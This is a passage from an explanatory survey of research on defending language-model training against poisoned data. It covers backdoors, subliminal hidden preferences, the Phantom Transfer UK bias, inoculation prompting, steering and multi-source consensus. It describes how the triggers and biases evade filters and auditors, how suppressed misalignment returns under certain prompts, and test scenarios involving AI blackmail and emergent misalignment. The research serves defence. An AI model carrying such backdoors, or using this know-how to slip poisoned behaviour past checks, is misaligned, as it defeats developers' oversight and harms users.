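Phantom Transfer's main datasets contained no trigger or harmful content for the rewriting model to remove or change. One answer listed three tasks people forget before a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrased version replaced the British "bin liners" with "trash bags" but kept all three items. If a bias affects the choice of content as well as the wording, paraphrasing leaves much of it in place. The attack also worked better with open-ended requests, which gave the teacher model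 more choice in how to answer. With 5,000 such examples, Gemma-3 named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open requests. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn similar associations between wording, framing and the targets, but nobody has identified which features carry the bias.

Nobody appears to have tried open-book rewriting on Phantom Transfer. It might do better than paraphrasing, because rewriting with trusted examples can change the content of an answer as well as its wording. But the more of the answer the rewriting model changes, the closer it comes to writing a new one and replacing the teacher.

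### Dropping prompts or changing the teacher

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report from June 2026, compared these two remedies in a case with no attacker. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is post-training on example answers.) The researchers studied three unwanted traits of Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told they were wrong, denying the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

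Researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model that largely lacks traits such as date confusion and blackmail. The trained model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own training data. Models trained with two other teacher models followed the same pattern. Because the prompts were identical, the answers must have caused the difference.

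The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role play.

| Change to the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the selected prompts and keep Gemini's other answers | Almost no effect on the trait |
| Use Olmo's answers for the selected prompts and Gemini's for the rest | The trait disappears |
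| Use Gemini's answers for the selected prompts and Olmo's for the rest | The trait appears |

Dropping the prompts leaves the student without examples of how to behave in such cases, so it generalises from Gemini's other answers. If the answers are replaced instead, the student has examples of different behaviour to learn from. In the experiments on later training, clean data removed backdoors in a similar way, and it worked best when it contradicted the planted behaviour. A filter can't supply contradicting examples because it can only delete data.

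Changing the prompts, by contrast, reduced negative emotion, while changing the teacher had little effect on it, so changing the teacher isn't a general cure. The blackmail result is also hard to interpret, because Olmo may not be capable enough to recognise the opportunity for blackmail.

Student models don't always inherit their teacher's traits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions, but the students were no more censored than the American model they started from. The researchers work for a company that released one of these financial models, so they had an interest in the result. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, by contrast, Conmy found that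 political censorship could pass from teacher to student even after the obvious examples were filtered out. The subject of the training data may matter, since a teacher has few occasions to censor anything when answering questions about finance.

### Signals spread across a dataset

A signal too faint to identify any single example can be obvious in a whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues' classifier sorted examples into five classes: clean, or favouring one of the four targets. It was right roughly 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If it does equally well on every class and spreads its errors evenly, it labels 30% of the pro-UK examples as pro-UK, but also 17.5% of the clean ones, which makes it nearly useless for deciding what to delete.

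Suppose a developer runs the classifier on 1,000 examples from one supplier. If they are all clean, it labels about 175 of them as pro-UK, give or take 12. If they are all poisoned, it labels about 300. The developer can be almost certain which is the case, and can reject the supplier without identifying a single bad example. This requires provenance records that show which examples came from the same source.

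Averaging across a dataset works badly when only a few examples are poisoned. If 1% of the examples favour the United Kingdom, the expected count rises from 175 to only about 176 per 1,000. The developer would need more than 800,000 examples to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. Filters that score individual examples are therefore better suited to detecting a rare, conspicuous trigger, while tests that average over a dataset are better suited to detecting a faint bias in everything a teacher writes.

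The classifier required the possible targets to be specified in advance. In November 2026, *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, presented GradDiff, which identified the planted trait in the Phantom Transfer data without this information. The name refers to gradients, which measure what a model will learn more directly than the meaning of the text does. But the researchers had both poisoned and clean datasets, and a company that buys data has no clean version for comparison.

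Earlier research also found more information in gradients than in activations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared an untrained student's average activations on poisoned and control data and found no trace of the planted animal preference. The average gradients contained a weak trace. Adding this trace to the activations shifted a Gemma model's preferences, but not a Llama model's. The researchers thought they would probably have missed the trace if they hadn't known which preference to look for.

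*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares several datasets from one teacher by training on each and examining the resulting changes to the model. A hidden trait should push every change in the same direction, while averaging the changes should partly cancel out the effects of the different tasks. If the trait's part of the average is three times as strong as the part due to skills the tasks share, it makes up about 90% of the average by squared length. The method assumes that the trait is present in every dataset and isn't needed for any of the tasks, so it could miss a trait that an attacker put in only one dataset, or one that made the student better at its work.

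Another option is to search for the trait directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions a method that recovers a hidden trait from the training data by optimising a prompt. If an instruction such as "you love owls" makes the original model more likely to write the suspect text, the instruction may describe how the teacher differed from that model.

None of these methods has been tested against an attacker who had practised evading it, and practice can defeat a monitor. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a stress test in which an AI model, given enough attempts, wrote training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned. Because of the homeopathic effect that Clarke and colleagues found, developers should test the mixture they will train on as well as each supplier's contribution.

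### Auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues also examined the models after training. They used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the suspect model and another reviews the conversation. Petri's scores barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Asking the model about its favourite things worked much better. A language model judged the answers and found them suspicious in 100% of the evaluations of models with the ordinary bias, compared with 30% for the clean model. A single suspicious result is therefore weak evidence, but a developer can repeat the questions and compare the rate with that of a model known to be clean.

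A third method, having the model complete a sentence such as "My loyalty is to", had mixed results. Both this method and direct questioning worked substantially less well on the models with backdoors, as tests without the trigger usually do.

Auditors would think to ask a model about its favourite things only if they already suspected that kind of bias. Draganov and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's internal activations before and after training, which might reveal a planted preference without anyone guessing the right question. They did not test this method on their own backdoors.

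## Experiments on changing how language models learn from suspect data

No filter stopped the Phantom Transfer attack for all four of its targets, so a developer may have to train on data that still contains poison. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep suspect data but change what a model learns from it. Most of their methods require the developer to name an unwanted trait in advance. A more recent method needs only a record of which supplier provided each example.

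### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the behaviour the model should not learn, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) tested this on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these examples teaches a model both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals, and the reverse happened when the instruction asked for capitals.

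The results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, also depended on the prompt used in testing. After inoculation against Spanish, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time if the test prompt asked it to be concise, but 35% if the prompt just called it a helpful assistant. After inoculation against capitals, it wrote ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time with either prompt. Without inoculation, it showed only one of the two habits at most 3% of the time.

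Tan and colleagues think the method works because training changes a model less when the data doesn't surprise it. As an illustration, suppose the probability p that the model answers in Spanish depends on a single score h:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

The loss on a Spanish answer is −log p, and its gradient with respect to h has size 1 − p. If the model would normally answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the gradient has size 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 99%, the size falls to 0.01, so training does little to change the model's choice of language. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them.

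Another of their experiments supports this explanation. The researchers first taught Qwen to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Adding that sentence to the capitalised Spanish answers then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. In a similar test with German, a name that the model had not first learned to associate with the language gave no protection.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed the method at the same time in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained one model on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. They also found a way to choose an instruction by measuring how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, this measure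 had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 with how well the instruction worked. The exception was a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

Small changes in wording can still matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### Backdoors and hidden preferences

Tan and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor in 12,000 programming examples. Half contained a trigger and insecure code, and the other half contained neither. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. In this experiment, the model did so only when the trigger was present.

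The researchers added the same instruction to all 12,000 examples, so they didn't need to know which were poisoned. An instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" greatly weakened the backdoor, even though it didn't specify the token. Instructions that mentioned malice or unusual behaviour but no trigger were much less effective. A defender therefore needs to guess what kind of trigger the attacker used. Describing an unusual token might not help against the file path in Hu and colleagues' attack, or against a trigger made up of the whole context.

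Preventing a hidden preference required a more specific instruction. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time, and a model trained on the lists did so 25% of the time. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one that told the model to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that a developer who suspected a hidden preference for some animal would have to name the right one.

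Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation that the method requires knowing the behaviour in advance. They also found that it sometimes made models more willing to obey harmful requests, and that repeating the training data more often could weaken the protection. Using it on clean data did not significantly harm the skills they were teaching, although in one case it made the model worse at following instructions.

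### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation prompting can tie unwanted behaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call misalignment conditional if it appears only when a prompt resembles the training data or the inoculation instruction.

One experiment mixed 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format, which became a backdoor trigger. The researchers trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", then used the trigger and asked each model its name.

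| Training | Extra instruction during the test | How often the model called itself Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 31% |
| Inoculated | None | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| Inoculated | The training instruction | Nearly 100% |
| Inoculated | "When roleplaying, be funny!" | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The researchers left one of the ten models out of the later tests because inoculation had failed on it. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some models. A different inoculation instruction, about answering personal questions as a famous person from the twentieth century might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to that instruction restored it. Developers therefore can't use a successful test of one instruction to predict how another will behave.

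Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which prompts bring suppressed behaviour back. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of bad advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) and 48.1% with the training instruction. Part of that increase may come from the models simply following the instruction to be malicious.

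Prompts were more effective triggers when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the text. In a test with capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Developers could use internal similarity to choose test prompts for their own inoculation instruction, which they know, but not for an attacker's unknown trigger.

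Conditional misalignment also occurs without inoculation, when developers dilute bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to format answers as Python code. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when they increased the share of insecure code to 90%. This resembles homeopathic learning, in which clean data helps a model connect the poison to a trigger.

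Two changes to training reduced the problem without eliminating it. When GPT-4.1 trained on false answers it had written itself, the inoculation instruction later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers. Training on self-written answers doesn't help much against poisoning, because the attacker writes the poisoned examples.

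The other change was to include written reasoning in the training answers. With reasoning included, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it. But training on the same new answers with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%, so the reasoning explains only a small part of the difference.

Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues cite the company's finding that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its own successful attempts. They suggest the method works better in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own training data and reasons before it answers, but they didn't test full reinforcement learning themselves.

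### Did the instruction work, or just the change of prompt?

Researchers usually train a model with the inoculation instruction and test it without that instruction. If the model ties everything it learned to the training prompt, the unwanted behaviour will be rarer in the test whatever the instruction said. Some of the measured benefit could therefore come from the change of prompt alone.

Both original groups tested whether the change of prompt alone explains the benefit by training with unrelated instructions. For example, Wichers and colleagues told a model not to write any code in C#, and Tan and colleagues used a placebo worded much like their real instruction. The placebo didn't prevent emergent misalignment, and the unrelated instructions worked far less well than the real ones. The change of prompt therefore can't explain most of the benefit in these tests, though it could explain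 some of it, and more in other settings.

Inoculation can also suppress what the developer wants the model to learn. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it also became worse at learning to use capitals. Anyone who measured only the unwanted trait would have judged the inoculation a success.

### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, respond to both criticisms. They argue that if every example has the same instruction, the data doesn't show the model how to behave without it. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, changes the training set as follows:

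1. Use a classifier to find examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait.
2. Give these safe examples varied prompts that don't ask for the trait. Some are neutral, some are irrelevant (such as a fact about snow leopards), and some forbid the trait.
3. Give all other examples the inoculation instruction.
4. Repeat the safe examples until they make up a larger share of the training set.

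The main experiments used 5,000 training examples. Of these, 3,750 showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. The other 1,250, or 25% of the training set, were repeats of 250 safe examples, a number equal to 5% of the set.

Under prompts that didn't ask for it, the unwanted trait then appeared no more often than in a model trained entirely on safe data, averaged over five pairs of traits. The models also kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation. Even 1% of distinct safe data greatly reduced the unwanted trait under such prompts. But repeating the same examples didn't reliably strengthen the wanted trait; that took more distinct examples.

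This method uses the same kind of contrast that creates a backdoor in homeopathic learning, except that the developer chooses the trigger. The inoculation instruction still brings the behaviour out, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by adding the instruction to some safe examples too. They also put a password in the instruction on the harmful examples, so that the developer could later block the password in users' prompts. This made the behaviour much harder to bring out without the password, but in some settings the password alone brought out part of the behaviour.

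Mistakenly putting safe examples in the inoculated group did little harm, but putting harmful examples in the safe group quickly restored the unwanted trait, because the model was then trained on them with ordinary prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend inoculating every example that the classifier is unsure about.

They introduced these mistakes artificially, while an attacker would try to cause them. With the main settings, each example in the safe group appears five times on average, so a poisoned example that fooled the classifier would have five times the usual weight. Draganov and colleagues' fully informed judge missed nearly all the poison, so a classifier could make many such mistakes. A developer could avoid this by taking the safe examples from a trusted source. A person could check 250 examples by hand, but couldn't see a trait hidden in lists of numbers.

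### Steering the model during training

Preventative steering acts on the model's internal state instead of its prompt. Researchers first find a persona vector v, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. During training, they add it to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + c · v

The constant c sets the strength of the added vector. Because the vector supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it from the data. The researchers remove the vector after training. Wichers and colleagues describe this as a variant of inoculation prompting.

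In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that taught either sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, training raised the models' scores for these traits to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores with steering at its strongest setting, c = 3, and the effect of hallucination steering on how often the models complied with harmful requests.

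| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without and with hallucination steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% and 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% and 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% and 6.3% |

Steering suppressed the traits only partly, and had almost no effect on hallucination in Llama. Steering against hallucination changed refusals, which it wasn't meant to affect, much more than hallucination itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had made the models less likely to refuse and that steering counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy suppressed its target trait more and changed refusals only modestly, but not always for the better. It raised the success rate of harmful requests to Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, although results on another safety test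 improved. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in safety. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Learning what several sources agree on

A developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can compare data from different suppliers. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that datasets made independently for the same task will teach the same useful skill but have different side effects. Their method has three stages:

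1. Train a separate copy of the original model on each supplier's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. Discard the suppliers' answers and write new ones to the same prompts, choosing each token from the predictions that the teachers share.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the new answers.

The simplest rule gives each token v a score equal to the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

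s(v) = min of π₁(v), π₂(v), …, π_m(v)

The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose one teacher starts 90% of its answers with "Eagle" and 10% with "The", while another starts 90% with "Topaz" and 10% with "The". Averaging their predictions would produce an unwanted first word 90% of the time. The minimum rule uses the lower of the two teachers' probabilities for each word, so "Eagle" and "Topaz" both score zero and every answer starts with "The".

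A second rule compares each teacher's probability for a token with the original model's. If every teacher has raised the probability, the rule uses the smallest increase, and if every teacher has lowered it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise, it keeps the original probability. The rule then rescales these scores. For example, if the original probability is 10% and two teachers have raised it to 25% and 15%, the score before rescaling is 15%. If only one teacher has raised it, the score stays at 10%.

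Narang and colleagues tested the first rule with two teachers that both ended their answers with a joke but began them with different unwanted words. The student included the joke's opening marker in 94.1% of its answers and used neither unwanted word in 320 attempts. They tested the second rule on subliminal learning, with two teachers that had acquired preferences for pandas and eagles from lists of numbers. The student included the joke marker 86.2% of the time, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's.

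A third test used a more practical skill, identifying the purpose of a user's request. All four teachers learned this skill from the same examples, and one, two or three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students correctly identified the purpose of 86.4–87.5% of requests, compared with 65.8% for the original model, and gave bad medical advice 2.5–5.0% of the time. The method worked even with three bad teachers because the rule required all four to agree, so a single good teacher could block a change.

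Requiring unanimous agreement also lets one poor source block a useful skill. When only three of four teachers had learned to tell jokes, the minimum rule produced no joke markers in 128 answers. Using the third-highest probability instead of the lowest meant that three teachers were enough, and the marker returned in 104 answers. But in the medical test, the same threshold let through bad advice in 1 of 80 answers with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three. The developer therefore has to estimate how many sources might share the same fault.

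The method assumes that the developer knows which source each example came from, and that more sources teach the useful skill than teach any one harmful behaviour. An attacker who poses as several suppliers can violate the second assumption. The researchers constructed the sources used in the experiments, and no source adapted its data to the consensus rule. A backdoor in the original model could also survive, since every teacher and the student start from that model.

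### Protection against a trait nobody suspected

To limit the influence of poison, inoculation prompting needs an instruction that makes the attacker's chosen behaviour more likely. Otherwise, the gradient from a poisoned example can be as large as in ordinary training. Steering has the same weakness when the vector represents the wrong trait.

| Method | What the developer has to know | Effect on an unsuspected trait |
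|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | The trait, sometimes exactly | No reliable protection |
| Stratified inoculation | The trait, and some examples without it | No reliable protection |
| Preventative steering | The trait, well enough to find its vector | Unpredictable side effects |
| Consensus among sources | Where each example came from | Suppresses the trait if too few sources teach it |

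The two methods would have different weaknesses against Phantom Transfer's hidden bias towards the United Kingdom, though nobody appears to have tested either on this attack. Judging by the owl experiment, an instruction to have a favourite country might not prevent the bias. A developer who knew to name the United Kingdom would already have discovered most of the attack. Consensus would not require that knowledge, but it would need comparable datasets from other suppliers without the same bias. If one supplier had provided all the data, every teacher would share the bias and the student would learn it.

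Consensus is closer to a robust objective than the other methods because it limits what one source can contribute without needing to identify the harm first. It also handles a supplier whose whole dataset is poisoned, an attacker that Levine and Feizi's certificates don't cover well. Such a supplier could affect every vote in their method, whereas training one model per supplier confines the poison to one model.

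Narang and colleagues don't prove a limit on what their student can learn from a bad source. A developer who wanted such a proof could apply the voting argument to suppliers instead of examples. If four models, each trained on a different supplier's data, all predict the same next token, changing one supplier's entire dataset can alter only one vote, so the original prediction still wins by at least three votes to one. The developer would have to run all four models whenever the system was in use, whereas the consensus method needs only the student.
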